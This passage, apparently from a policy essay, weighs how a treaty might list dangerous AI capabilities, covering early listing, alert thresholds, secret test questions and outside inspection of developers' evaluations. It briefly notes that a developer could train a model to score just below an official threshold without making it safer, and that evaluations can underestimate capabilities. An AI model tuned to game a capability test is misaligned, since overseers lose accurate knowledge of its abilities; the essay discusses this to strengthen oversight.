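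Supporters of early listing argue that some harms leave no chance to correct a mistake. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already impose strict precautions against disasters they consider far less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. Governments took more than two years to list the Novichok agents after the Salisbury attack, and AI models could become far more capable in that time.

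Critics can reply that forecasts of dangerous abilities are often uncertain and that restrictions have drawbacks. Hong's trial, which took place the same summer Anthropic was applying extra safeguards to Opus 4, found no significant advantage for novices. Those safeguards may have come earlier than necessary. If a treaty had required every developer to apply them, some might have had to withdraw useful products for little gain. Governments could also exaggerate a forecast to hold back a foreign competitor.

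The cyber evidence favours acting early, since OpenAI's preliminary concern about Astra soon proved correct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the interim restrictions delayed the model by weeks and that OpenAI released it on 3 September. But that is one case, and the company was forecasting the ability of a model it already had. A treaty body would often judge models several years ahead, with much less evidence.

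How long governments should wait for evidence depends on whether the harm could be reversed. Companies can often repair damaged computer systems, and Google's framework recommends a moderate level of security for its cyber threshold partly because defenders can adapt. An engineered epidemic might come without a smaller incident first to warn governments. They could therefore reasonably list a biological capability on weaker evidence than a cyber one.

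Google also uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google as saying the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. A treaty could require outside testing when a model reaches an alert threshold and impose more burdensome duties only at the critical level. A false alarm would then take some of a developer's time and money but wouldn't keep its model off the market.

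### Would the criteria tell people what to build?

Publishing a list of dangerous capabilities could show a hostile government or a criminal group which ones to pursue. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold on the official test without making the model safer.

The first concern seems minor for the entries themselves, because people who want weapons already know what help they need, and the three companies publish their thresholds. Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention describes nerve agents by their molecular structure, which is far more specific than a sentence describing an AI capability.

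Detailed tests are riskier to publish. Questions about the hardest steps in making a pathogen would show which steps matter most, and a developer could train a model on the questions. A treaty body could publish the threshold but keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. But a government whose company failed a secret test might not trust the result. Letting a few of its experts inspect the test under confidentiality rules would help, although each extra reader would make a leak more likely.

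### Can outsiders check what developers know?

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models and have commercial reasons to interpret it favourably. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI for disclosing facts about Astra that went against the company's interest, but objected that OpenAI had itself set the Critical threshold, designed the scale and made the assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

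A developer can underestimate a model's capabilities without being dishonest. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as allowing it several attempts, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. An outside tester might have noticed the omission sooner and would have had less reason to play it down.

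Companies have begun to use outside testers and reviewers. Google's October 2026 report includes independent testing for biological, cyber and manipulation risks. Anthropic requires a full external review when a risk report covers a model above its AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they see a nearly unredacted report. Anthropic still chooses them, with the approval of an independent trust that helps oversee the company.

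A treaty could go further by letting its own inspectors choose the tests and run them on the developer's computers, so that the developer would not have to hand over the model. This would work fairly well for biology and cyberattack, but less well for automated AI research, because the best evidence there is how quickly a company's own research is moving. To check that, inspectors would need internal records of experiments and staff time, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.
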